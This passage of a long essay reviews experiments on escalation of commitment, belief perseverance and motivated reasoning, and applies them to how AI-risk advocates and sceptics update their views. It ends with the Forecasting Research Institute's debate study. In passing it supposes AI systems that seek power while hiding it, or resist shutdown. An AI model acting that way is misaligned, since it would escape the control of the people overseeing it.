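| The participant, bad results | $13.07 million | $8.41 million |
| The participant, good results | $9.18 million | $11.49 million |
| Someone else, bad results | $9.43 million | $6.99 million |
| Someone else, good results | $8.35 million | $9.02 million |

Responsibility again raised the amount that people gave to the earlier choice, by about 0.4 standard deviations. But bad results lowered that amount, whereas in 1976 they had raised it. Staw had also found the interaction on which his theory depends, with responsibility mattering more after failure than after success. In the replication this interaction was not significant (p = 0.27), and the difference was in the opposite direction. Responsibility added about $2.5 million after good results and $1.4 million after bad ones, compared with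 $0.8 million and $3.6 million in Staw's data.

Dhanda and colleagues count the effect of responsibility as support for self-justification. This seems generous, because a successful choice needs no justifying. The responsible participants also did not favour their own choice overall. Across good and bad results, they gave it an average of $9.95 million. Someone who did not care who had made the first choice would give it $10 million on average, because she would give the stronger division the same amount whether or not it was the one chosen earlier. People who had inherited the choice gave it only $8.0 million. Perhaps most people felt that the other division deserved a turn, and having made the choice themselves cancelled that feeling.

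The random assignment also did not fully isolate responsibility, because responsible participants picked the division they liked better, while the others inherited a choice they might have opposed from the start. In 2009 Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey proposed that this difference in preference, rather than a need to justify themselves, could produce the responsibility effect. The same doubt applies to AI risk. The founder of a safety institute presumably found the arguments for it more convincing than the person who later takes it over, so the founder's greater persistence may show only that she still finds them convincing.

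It is also unclear what a sensible participant should have done, because the figures show which division earned more but not what another million dollars would earn in either. A student could reasonably have thought that the weaker division needed the money most. In the 1976 experiment, even students with no responsibility gave slightly more after bad results than after good ones.

### Other attempts to repeat Staw's result

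Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (Economics and Business Review, 2021) ran Staw's scenario in Polish with 365 people and found no effect of responsibility (p = 0.83). Participants gave more to the division that was doing better. The researchers describe this preference as consistent with Staw, but he found the opposite.

With a sample of that size, Białek and colleagues would almost certainly have detected an effect as large as the one Dhanda and colleagues reported, so the two replications conflict. It may matter that Staw asked the students responsible for the first choice to write a short justification of it, and that Białek and colleagues left this step out because they thought it would confuse the test. If the effect depends on having put one's reasons in writing, it should be stronger among people who have published books and essays about AI risk, though no experiment here tests that directly.

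Older studies are no more consistent. In *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, Singer and Singer (1986) studied only participants who were responsible for the earlier choice and received bad results, and they found no escalation. Some participants cut the funds for their earlier choice, and others split the money about equally. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation but that neither was necessary. Białek and colleagues list further attempts, including one in which German participants escalated and Chinese participants did not.

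Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, tested the idea with the standard methods of experimental economics. Their subjects reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the first investment themselves. This suggests that responsibility can matter when money is at stake, though reacting differently does not necessarily mean investing more. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry on *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, also lists a 2022 paper by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt on whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation, and records the outcome as mixed.

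Dhanda and colleagues ran a second test of responsibility, based on a 2007 study by Wong and Kwong. Participants imagined waiting for a bus and having a bet on whether it would arrive soon. In one version they had made the bet themselves, and in the other they had taken it over from a friend. In the original study, people who had made the bet themselves were much keener to continue it. Dhanda and colleagues found no such difference among 568 Americans.

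The experiments make it quite likely that past spending affects some decisions, at least hypothetical ones. They give much less support to the claim that people invest more in their own choices because those choices have failed. Critics usually mean this second claim when they accuse an opponent in the AI debate of doubling down.

### Time and effort

People who have worked on AI risk for years have mostly invested time and effort, while the meta-analysis by Roth and colleagues covers only money. Sunk time may well affect people differently, because they track it less carefully than money. Dilip Soman compared the two in experiments in 2001. *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (Petrov, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports an attempt to replicate and extend those experiments.

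Earlier work on mental effort had produced inconsistent results. In *Throwing good effort after bad*, Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 36 and 89 people. Participants decided whether to solve a hard sum for a "project" with a stated chance of paying off. Some projects then required a second sum, and participants could continue or quit. Participants were more willing to attempt a sum if they had already solved one for the same project. This held for 84 percent of people in one experiment and 92 percent in the other.

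Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that these projects had also taken up more time, so time as well as effort may have made participants want to continue. Participants also reached the second choice only if they had said yes to the first, so those second choices came disproportionately from moments when they felt like working. The comparison between easy and hard first sums avoids most of this problem, and it showed a smaller effect. A harder first sum made people more willing to continue only when the next sum was hard too. Even then, they may have continued because they felt warmed up. A researcher who takes on another difficult problem after solving one may likewise be responding to a gain in skill or confidence, which is a good reason to go on.

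### Persisting in front of an audience

Students who fill in a questionnaire have no reputation to lose. In a 1979 experiment, Fox and Staw simulated that risk by having business students play administrators, some with insecure jobs and some facing resistance to their policy. Those with both problems committed the most to a policy that was going badly. An advocate with nervous donors and hostile critics is in a similar position, and criticism meant to make her reconsider could strengthen her commitment.

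Ronay and colleagues, in *Pride before the fall* (2017), found that overconfident people escalated more when their commitment was public but not when it was private. Sunk costs alone don't easily explain this, since the money is equally lost in both cases. A wish to look competent explains it better. If so, the people who speak most confidently about AI risk in public would find it hardest to back down there, and their private decisions might be better evidence of what they think.

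In three experiments with 3,888 participants, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner found that observers placed more trust in people who escalated than in people who did not. *Staying the course* (2022) also argues that the escalators were more trustworthy. If so, the observers' trust was reasonable, since someone who sticks with a losing project may also keep promises.

In economic models where a manager hides a failing project to look talented, the audience must be unable to see the failure. A reward for loyalty could work even when everyone can see it. Supporters of an AI safety group or a prominent sceptic might notice that a prediction had failed and still admire the person who made it for standing firm. She would then have a reason to persist that was unrelated to the evidence, and she could act on it without deceiving herself. But trusting her character is different from trusting her forecasts,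 and a listener who wants to know how dangerous AI is should care mainly about the forecasts.

### How responsibility could change beliefs

Nearly all of these experiments measure spending, and a person can waste money on a project without misjudging its prospects. Parts of the AI debate are about funding, but most of it is about what is true. Arkes and Blumer took one of the few measurements of belief, and found a seven-point difference in the doomed plane's estimated chance of success.

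In *Biased information processing in the escalation paradigm* (2012), Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt found that people responsible for an earlier decision evaluated new information in a way that favoured that decision. Responsibility may therefore affect what people believe. If this happens over a career, the bias could build up, because each slightly generous reading would make the next one look more reasonable. It would also be hard for others to spot, because the person would have read the right papers and could cite every objection, but would give them the wrong weight.

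Prior preferences are a problem here too, since people who already favoured an option have some reason to doubt a report against it. The useful comparison is between people who started with the same opinion and differ only in whether they had to act on it.

### What was supposed to help

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of making people more willing to abandon a losing course. Two became standard advice. One is to set a minimum target in advance and change course if the project misses it. The other is to judge decision-makers by how carefully they decided rather than by the outcome, so that they have less to lose by admitting a bad result. A 2021 replication failed to reproduce the benefits.

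Both ideas may still be sensible for other reasons. A target written down in advance makes it harder to redefine success later, whether or not it changes a person's motives. For example, the director of a research programme on AI oversight could say in January which result by December would persuade her to stop. Her promise might not be enough to make her stop, but if she got that result and carried on, her board would at least know that she had changed the standard.

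Another remedy is to give the later decision to someone else. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested this in a working organization in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, because most of the advice had come from studies of students. They found conditional support for making different people responsible for the first decision and later ones, but none for reducing the risk of failure, which had also been recommended.

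Funders could easily apply the first of these remedies, for example by having one officer approve a grant and another decide on its renewal. It works less well for beliefs, because a person can't hand over her own opinion for review and then adopt the verdict on trust. But she can ask someone without a stake to assess a particular study and compare the assessment with her own.

One drawback of handing a decision to newcomers is that they can withdraw support from a success as readily as from a failure, as the table above shows. In the replication by Dhanda and colleagues, people who had inherited a choice gave it less money after bad results, as they should if the results were informative, but they also gave it less after good ones. They put only $9.02 million of the $20 million into a division that had recovered while the other declined.

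### Leaving too early

An adviser who worries only about escalation will recommend quitting too often. Nickel and colleagues (2026) have studied the opposite error, abandoning a good project too early. Other researchers have found it while studying something else. Białek and colleagues describe an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same people showed a sunk cost effect in hypothetical stories but a reverse effect in their actual behaviour, where earlier investment made them less willing to continue.

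That result is a problem for anyone who relies on questionnaires, because it suggests that people may imagine themselves as more stubborn than they are. The reversal may occur because people set themselves informal budgets. Roth and colleagues discuss work by Chip Heath in which people became less willing to invest once they had exceeded such a budget. Budgets like this can stop people from spending more on a failing investment, but can also make them give up when one more payment would be worthwhile.

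Suppose a researcher has allowed herself five years to solve a problem and has used them up. She thinks another year would give her a 30 percent chance of a result worth ten years of ordinary work. That year has an expected value of three years of ordinary work, so she should carry on. If she stops because the five years are over, she gives up that expected gain and bases her decision on a sunk cost, just as someone who carries on because of those years does.

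Both camps in the AI debate could make this mistake. A sceptic might abandon a sound criticism of language models after a few embarrassing years of steady improvement in the models. A safety researcher might drop a promising method because it had produced no results by the date she had in mind. Neither would look entrenched, and people who admire a change of mind might praise them.

### From an hour in the laboratory to a decade of work

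These findings apply most clearly to decisions about particular budgets. A grant-maker deciding whether to renew a project that has missed its targets faces much the same decision as the students with the radar-evading plane. She has the figures in front of her, has already spent some of the money, and could put the rest to better use. The published evidence suggests that people in her position will on average be somewhat too willing to continue, especially if the project is nearly finished.

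A decade of public argument is very different from anything in the experiments. In the study by Bogdanov and colleagues, an investment lasted a few seconds. Staw's scenario covered five years, but participants read about them on a single sheet of figures. The theater experiment followed people for nine months, and the effect appeared only in the first six. Real careers involve incomes and friendships, which could make the effect far stronger, but people also have years to reconsider or leave, which could make it weaker. Because some do leave, those who remain after ten years are not a random sample of those who started.

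The stakes also differ, since most participants in the experiments risked nothing. Work by Negrini and colleagues suggests that people facing real choices can do the opposite of what they say they would do. Someone whose mistake could contribute to human extinction, or to the needless restriction of a useful technology, has strong reasons to get the answer right, but also strong reasons to avoid discovering that she has been wrong for ten years. We can't tell from the experiments which reasons would prevail.

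The largest difference between these experiments and the AI risk case is that an experimenter tells participants when their project is failing, which nobody can do for a view of AI risk. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent each year and another puts it at 0.01 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe would have a probability of about 82 percent on the first view and 99.9 percent on the second. An observer who began with equal confidence in the two views should lower their confidence in the more alarming one only from 50 to 45 percent. Someone who held that view could reasonably stay worried after the ten years without escalating their commitment, because the decade would be only weak evidence against it.

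It is similarly hard to judge whether capability gains have proved sceptics of AI risk wrong. These gains can refute a sceptic's prediction that language models would never do useful mathematics, but they bear less directly on a claim that capable systems will be controllable. Before an observer can call her persistence escalation, he has to show that the view she actually holds has failed, which is usually what they disagree about.

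## Experiments on belief perseverance and identity-protective cognition

It is hard to show that someone clings to a belief, because it is rarely clear how far a piece of evidence should have moved her. In the 1970s psychologists got around this by giving people made-up evidence, letting them form a belief from it, and then telling them the truth, a step called "debriefing". Anyone who believes the debriefing should generally return to her original view, so the experimenters can measure how far she falls short.

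### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

*Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments, with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and were then told that they had done well or badly. The experimenters had assigned this feedback at random in advance, and later told them so. Participants understood this, but those told they had done well still rated their own ability more highly than those told they had done badly. In the second experiment, other students who watched the test and overheard the debriefing also kept their first impressions of the person they had watched, although their own pride was not at stake.

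In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) tested whether the same would happen with a general theory about the world. Sixty Stanford students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, including each man's answers to a test of his willingness to take risks. The successful man was the risk-taker for half of the students and the cautious one for the rest. All of them wrote a page explaining the pattern. Two-thirds were then told that the experimenters had invented it and did not know the true relationship. Afterward, everyone estimated anonymously how much more often successful firefighters choose the risky answer than unsuccessful ones do.

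Students who never learned that the evidence was false gave an average estimate of 52 percentage points in the group with the successful risk-taker and −14 in the other. The averages were 36 and −1 among students who did learn it. Ten other students who had read no case studies gave an average of 26, so the false evidence had shifted estimates in both directions.

Anderson and his colleagues write that the theories survived virtually intact, which overstates the result a little. Between 57 and 71 percent of the original gap remained on the three measures they used. The reduction was not statistically significant, but each group that was not debriefed had only ten people, so a real reduction could easily have gone undetected.

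A second experiment, with 60 usable participants, tested whether writing the explanation mattered. Some students explained the pattern before they were told the truth, and others did not. The table shows how much of the gap remained after debriefing, as a share of the gap among students who were neither debriefed nor asked for an explanation.

| What students judged | Share of the gap left after explaining | Share left without explaining |
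|---|---|---|
| Difference in risk-taking between successful and failed firefighters | 67% | 48% |
| Answers to new test questions | 84% | 45% |
| Success of new trainees | 73% | 15% |

Each group had ten people. The effect of explaining was not significant on the first measure, but it was in the same direction on all three measures, and the combined score showed a clear effect.

### What hundreds of pages of explanation might do

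The students' explanations were easy to believe. Those who had read about a successful risk-taker often described a brave man who saves people from a burning building while a timid colleague stands by. Those who had read the opposite described a careful man who weighs the dangers while a reckless one plunges in. Neither story depends on the invented case studies, so each seems just as convincing after the case studies are discredited. One student warned the experimenters that their study would fail, because nobody could be made to believe the opposite of what that student had read.

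The type of explanation may also matter. In the first experiment, students who offered a general cause persevered more in their beliefs than those who only restated the details of the two cases. In the second experiment, the difference was smaller and not significant.

One writer might spend hundreds of pages on why AI will be dangerous, explaining why a system trained to pursue goals would seek power and hide this, and why its makers would notice too late. Another might explain at similar length why systems trained on text only imitate their sources and could never carry out a plan. If a laboratory withdraws an experiment that supported either writer's view, the mechanism implies that that writer will lose less confidence than a reader who knew only the result, and less than a journalist who collected incidents without explaining them. Researchers could test both predictions the next time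 a well-known result is withdrawn.

Losing only a little confidence would not by itself be a mistake. Anderson and colleagues concede that bad data can draw a person's attention to a real cause, or remind her of good evidence she had neglected. Many arguments about AI risk are also older than the systems they concern and never rested on a single set of results, so nobody can debrief a person about them.

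Chance decided which theory each student explained, and the students found both equally easy to explain. They could not all have been right. A good explanation is therefore only weak evidence that the thing it explains is real. Suppose a capable writer could produce a persuasive case with probability 0.9 if a claim were true and 0.8 if it were false. Her persuasive case should then raise a reader's credence in the claim from 50 percent to only 53 percent. Particular steps in the case might deserve more weight, but only if the reader can check them.

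None of these students had a career or reputation that depended on their beliefs about firefighters. Belief perseverance can arise within an hour in people who have invested nothing, so finding it in a veteran of the AI debate would not show that her investment caused it.

### Better corrections

In the early experiments, the standard debriefing often failed to correct participants' beliefs, but it told them little more than that the evidence was false. When Ross and colleagues used a fuller debriefing that also explained how first impressions can outlast the evidence behind them, participants generally gave up their mistaken views of themselves.

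Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, ran a modern version of the firefighter experiment with 366 people. They measured belief on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means that appetite for risk makes no difference to success. The average rose from 4.26 to 5.55 after people read an invented study. It fell to 5.10 when they learned that the study was invented, so the retraction alone undid about a third of the effect.

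The study then compared three remedies among the 251 people who were still at least 0.2 points above their starting positions. All the groups had started near 4.0. People who read three arguments for the opposite view ended at 3.87, those who had to come up with such arguments themselves ended at 4.78, and those who read a warning about belief perseverance ended at 4.73. A comparison group that got no remedy stayed at 5.25.

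The first of these results may overstate the benefit of reading counterarguments. Three arguments against a claim would lower belief in it even among people who had not been misled, so that group may have ended near its starting point because two distortions cancelled out. Still, reading the other side's arguments worked better than trying to imagine them. A writer who has spent years on one side of the AI debate would probably do better to read a critic than to imagine what one might say.

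Corrections also work better when they are specific. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, showed people a 45-second video of a theft and used leading questions to plant false details, such as the thief taking a camera instead of a wallet. After an ordinary debriefing, some people still gave the false answers a week later. In a second study, with 439 people, a debriefing that named the false details and explained how memory errors arise eliminated the effect.

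Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, followed up 1,547 people a week after they had read invented news stories about COVID-19 and then received a detailed correction. The average truth rating for such stories had fallen from 29 to 21 out of 100. The researchers corrected everyone for ethical reasons, so part of that fall could have other causes. But each person had seen only two of the four invented stories, chosen at random. A week later, people found the corrected stories slightly less believable than the invented ones they had not seen (19 against 22), so exposure seems to have done no lasting harm on average. People believed one story more than the others. It claimed that the designers of Ireland's contact-tracing app had worked for Cambridge Analytica, a firm notorious for misusing personal data, and 22 percent of people said they believed it even after a second debriefing.

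Debriefing works less well on political subjects. In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) found that false claims about COVID-19 vaccines raised hesitancy by 14 percentage points, and that it was still 8 points higher among people who had received a standard debriefing. Standard debriefing worked fairly well on trivial myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres. The researchers then tried a full fact-check followed by a box in which participants had to affirm that they had seen false information, which improved the accuracy of beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale. Some of that improvement may only reflect a desire to be consistent, since participants had just affirmed in writing that the claim was false, and the researchers did not check whether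 it lasted.

If a laboratory has to withdraw a result about dangerous model behaviour, it should say which claim was wrong, explain the error and give the corrected figure. Announcing only that the paper has been retracted will probably leave much of the belief in place.

### Rating a study and being moved by it

Retractions are rare, and people in a long dispute more often encounter new studies with conflicting results. Lord, Ross and Lepper tested this situation in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979). From 151 Stanford students, they picked 24 firm supporters of the death penalty and 24 firm opponents. Each student read two invented studies, one reporting that the death penalty deterred murder and one reporting that it did not. The experimenters swapped the studies' methods for half of the students, so a real difference in quality could not explain the results.

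The students rated how well each study had been done on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the study that favoured deterrence 1.5 and the other −1.6. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. This is biased assimilation, in which people judge evidence to be stronger when it agrees with them. Part of that difference could be reasonable, as the arithmetic of unequal scrutiny implies. But after reading both studies, supporters also said they had become 1.5 points more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents said they had become 1.7 points less favourable.

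Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, studied how people arrive at such ratings. People spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, produced more refutations of them, and then judged them weaker. The students' behaviour in the earlier experiment fits this. After seeing only a card with a study's result, both groups reported moving towards that result. Supporters moved 0.7 points against the death penalty after the unwelcome result, and opponents moved 0.4 points in favour. They moved away from unwelcome evidence only after reading the details and criticisms, which gave them material for refuting it.

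The famous finding that mixed evidence drives people apart came from an experiment with two weaknesses. It relied on students' own reports of how much their views had changed, and it had no comparison group that read nothing. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the original procedure and got much the same result. Supporters and opponents again rated the studies in line with their views and reported moving further towards their own side. But Guess and Coppock also randomly assigned people to receive different amounts of evidence for or against deterrence. Comparing these groups showed that supporters and opponents both moved towards the evidence they had received.

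Guess and Coppock found no backlash in their other two experiments either. One, on gun control, involved 2,122 Americans and took place within about three weeks of the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, when tempers were presumably high. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, a later list of corrections, changes some of the figures but none of the conclusions. They also describe work by Wood and Porter, who tried 36 versions of an experiment that had once appeared to show corrections backfiring, and found that only one version backfired.

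A person can therefore call a study poor and still shift their beliefs in response to it. When a prominent sceptic of AI risk publishes a long attack on a new safety paper, or a safety researcher publishes one on a reassuring paper, the attack shows how they rate the paper but doesn't show that their credence is unchanged.

These results are averages, as Guess and Coppock acknowledge, so a few people could have moved against the evidence unnoticed. Kuhn and Lao conclude in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) that mixed evidence does polarize people, but infrequently, and that some apparent cases are people with no opinion adopting a moderate one. People who have campaigned on AI for fifteen years might well be among the exceptions, and they would be too small a share of any national sample to noticeably change its average. *When Prophecy Fails*, the famous account of believers who grew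 more fervent after a failed prediction, covers one small group, so it cannot show how common such people are.

### Loyalty to a group or an ordinary prior

Kahan suggests a reason why some subjects are so much harder than others. An ordinary person's opinion on climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but she can lose friends over it. It is therefore sensible in one respect for her to hold the opinion her group expects, whatever the evidence. If he is right, people will use their reasoning ability to reach the conclusion that suits their group, and those with the most ability will be best at it.

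Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic tested identity-protective cognition in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017) with 1,111 American adults. Participants first took a test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers. They then read the results of an invented trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 improved and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 improved and 21 got worse. The untreated patients did better, since 84 percent of them improved compared with 75 percent of the treated ones, but the cream can seem to work at a glance because 223 is the biggest number. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effects on crime of a city ban on carrying concealed handguns. For half of the people in each version, the experimenters swapped the column headings, which reversed the correct answer.

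More numerate participants got the skin cream problem right more often, regardless of their politics. On the handgun ban problem, numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited the participant's political outlook, so the political divide on that problem was widest among the most numerate.

If the same were true of AI risk, the cleverest people in each camp would be the least reliable judges of results that went against their view. But the finding has not held up well. Persson and colleagues published a large preregistered replication in 2021, having committed to their analysis before they saw the data. People tended to give the answer that fitted their ideology, but in some tests this tendency did not depend on numeracy, and where it did, it appeared only among the most numerate. The researchers concluded that they had no good evidence for motivated numeracy.

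Tappin, Pennycook and Rand raised a deeper objection in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020). The experimenters assign the numbers at random, but they cannot assign people to political groups. Liberals and conservatives differ in their loyalties and also in their prior beliefs about whether gun control works. Suppose everyone double-checks a table when its apparent result surprises them, and numerate people gain the most from checking. Liberals and conservatives would then catch different errors, and the gap between them would be widest among the numerate, even if group loyalty had no effect.

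To separate the two causes, researchers would have to compare people who hold the same prior belief but belong to different groups, or change the social consequences of an answer. A defender of Kahan can object to the first comparison that many people got their prior beliefs from their group, so holding those beliefs constant hides part of the effect. That objection is fair, but it implies that the alleged bias occurred before the experiment, which didn't measure it.

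The same problem affects nearly all everyday accusations of tribalism in the AI debate. When a safety researcher and a professor from a sceptical department disagree about an evaluation of a new model, they have different colleagues to please, but they also had different expectations before reading it, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

### Is one side more rigid?

Political psychologists have argued for decades over whether closed-mindedness is mainly a fault of the right, of both sides equally, or of the extremes. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, brought together researchers who had defended each position to design a joint test. The researchers listed 44 ways other psychologists had measured rigidity, and the only one they all accepted was how far people change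 their beliefs when they see evidence.

Across two studies, 6,181 Americans rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, saw evidence for each statement, and rated it again. One statement was that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents, and its counterpart was that state economies do better under Republican governors. Depending on the statement, 54 to 68 percent of people moved their ratings towards the evidence, and 11 to 25 percent moved them away from it.

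Conservatives moved slightly less than liberals (17.7 points against 20.4 in the first study, and 12.8 against 14.7 in the second). People with more extreme views also tended to move a little less. But a one-standard-deviation increase in conservatism or extremism went with a difference of at most about 1.5 points, on a scale of change from −100 to 100. Bowes and her colleagues warn against basing broad claims about ideology and rigidity on effects this small.

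A smaller change in belief is not always worse, either. In the first study, the evidence was a single sentence attributing a finding to a university, which should hardly move an expert. Similar reasoning may apply to AI risk, where the people with the most extreme estimates are often among the best read.

Researchers who spent years looking for a difference in stubbornness between political camps, with thousands of participants, found hardly any. About a quarter of the variation in belief change came from stable differences between individuals, and ideology accounted for very little of that. The two AI camps are not political parties, and nobody in these studies read about AI, but the results are a reason to doubt that stubbornness is mainly a problem in one AI camp. It is probably more useful to ask how a particular person has responded to evidence than which camp she belongs to.

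### Professionals judging their own subject

Most participants so far were students or members of the public who knew little about the topic. Experts might do better because they know what a good study looks like, or worse because they have more to defend. The results of three studies of professionals all differed.

Of these studies, Jonathan Koehler's *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993) has the participants most like those in the AI dispute. Koehler sent reports of experiments on extrasensory perception to parapsychologists and to committed critics of parapsychology. Both groups thought more highly of a report when its results agreed with what they already believed. Their years of arguing about research methods didn't make their judgements of a report's quality independent of its results.

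Koehler also ran a laboratory experiment in which he gave science graduate students beliefs about fictitious topics. They too preferred studies that agreed with those beliefs, more so when the beliefs were stronger. The students had no careers invested in these topics, so a prior belief seems to be enough to produce the pattern. Investment might add to it among the parapsychologists and their critics, but Koehler's results can be explained without it.

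The results for judges were more encouraging. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Kahan and colleagues gave two problems of legal interpretation to 253 judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. One problem was whether people who left water containers in a desert nature reserve had broken a law against littering. Some participants read that the water was for migrants crossing the border, others that it was for a crew building a border fence.

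Members of the public split along cultural lines, depending on whom the water was for. Judges with different outlooks mostly agreed, whichever version they had read. Lawyers were nearly as consistent, and law students fell between the lawyers and the public. But when Kahan and his colleagues asked about the dangers of climate change and of legalizing marijuana, the judges were as divided as everyone else. Their impartiality was limited to the kind of question they had been trained to answer.

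Similarly, a machine learning specialist has made certain judgements thousands of times, such as whether a training run has gone wrong. Estimating the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe within thirty years involves technology, politics and human conduct together, and the specialist's estimate is probably more like the judges' views on climate change than their views on littering. This applies whether the estimate is high or low.

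The third group is psychologists, whose field has seen many well-known results fail to replicate. McDiarmid and colleagues, in *Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies* (2021), asked research psychologists how strong they thought certain effects were, before and after four large projects tried to reproduce them. The psychologists changed their minds in the direction of the new results, by about as much as they had predicted. They did not become more critical of a replication when criticizing it would have protected their earlier belief. The study also found no sign that personal investment made them change their minds less.

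But the psychologists changed their minds less than someone who trusted the replications should have, according to a Bayesian calculation. Suppose, for example, that a psychologist thinks an effect is about 0.4 standard deviations, give or take 0.2. A large replication then finds an effect of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. Because the replication is much more precise than her prior belief, she should now put the effect at about 0.07. If she settles halfway, at about 0.22, she is treating a large study as no more informative than her prior belief. She would need a specific reason to doubt the replication to justify that.

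Investment appeared to make no difference, which is good news, though the study cannot rule out a small effect. Most psychologists would lose only part of their body of work if one effect were discredited, and their employer would still have a reason to exist. The director of an institute devoted to AI risk, or an author whose books all argue that the risk is a fantasy, would lose far more if their view were discredited.

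Researchers' survey answers can also differ from what they do in print. Hardwicke et al. studied how researchers cited original findings after a replication had strongly contradicted them, and concluded that even such results do not necessarily lead the research community to correct itself. Individual scientists might privately accept a failed replication while they and their colleagues keep citing the original out of habit. If this happens in a field with agreed methods, we should expect the public positions of both AI camps to lag behind what some of their members think.

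### When expertise protects

Expertise alone does not seem to keep people from judging evidence by its conclusion, since Koehler's scientists were experts and still did this. The judges and psychologists did better, and both had a procedure for settling disputes that all sides accept, which parapsychologists and their critics lack. Judges learn a common way of reading statutes, explain their rulings in writing, and find out when a higher court overturns them. The psychologists received large replication studies that followed a plan fixed in advance and produced a number they could compare with their own estimate.

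This explanation is plausible but still a guess, because there are only three studies and the professions differ in many other ways. The judges' agreement also doesn't show that they were right, since a whole profession can be mistaken, and there is no outside fact that would settle whether water containers are litter.

On this view, experts on AI should be most trustworthy on questions where they get frequent feedback. Someone who forecasts what next year's models will be able to do learns within a year whether she was right, and after ten years she has a track record. Nobody has such a record on whether a very capable system would escape human control. A sceptic may have been right for a decade about exaggerated products, and a safety researcher about the pace of progress. Both have earned some trust on those subjects, but their success could easily make them and their readers too sure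 about the question of control, on which they have had no feedback.

McDiarmid and colleagues asked psychologists beforehand how much they would change their minds, and only because of this could they tell that the psychologists later did so by about as much as they had said. Part of that situation can be reproduced even in the dispute over AI risk. Before a major evaluation of a new AI system, the evaluation's organizers could ask members of both camps how likely they think a narrow claim is, such as that the system will resist being shut down, and how likely they would consider it after each possible result.

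## Studies of belief change about AI risk

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, paid 22 people with opposing views of AI risk to argue with one another for eight weeks. They also had to say in advance what would change their minds. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on evidence that would change either side's view. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives a full account, and a journal article followed in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

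### Eight weeks of argument

The institute had held a larger contest in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers objected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before and had too little time to absorb them, so the second project gave fewer people much more time.

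For the sceptical group, the institute picked 11 tournament participants who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, it wanted 11 people likely to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. It started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work that also paid for the project, and ended up with a mix of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well.

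The sceptics read a series of essays on why AI might transform the world this century, and most attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each tried to summarize the other's view. The rest of the debate took place on a private forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

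| Credence in existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another changed theirs only to correct a typing error. Half of the 22 participants therefore moved towards the other side, but not by much.

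Even that change may not have come from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who became less worried said it was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had come out just before the project began. One of the other three cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared, which could have come from the discussions. The institute had no comparison group that followed the news without debating, so nobody can say how much these participants' views would have changed anyway.

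Scholars who work with their rivals on other subjects seldom report clear conversions either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of such scholars said that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they had not, and 41 percent gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. The comparison is loose because those scholars described changes of mind in words, while the institute recorded probabilities.

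### Understanding without agreement

At the end, everyone listed the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics said that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is very hard, and that the case for alarm rests on theory with few real examples. The concerned participants gave much the same list when they summarized the sceptics. The sceptics summarized the concerned side about as well, naming fast progress, the difficulty of controlling advanced systems, and commercial pressure to be careless.

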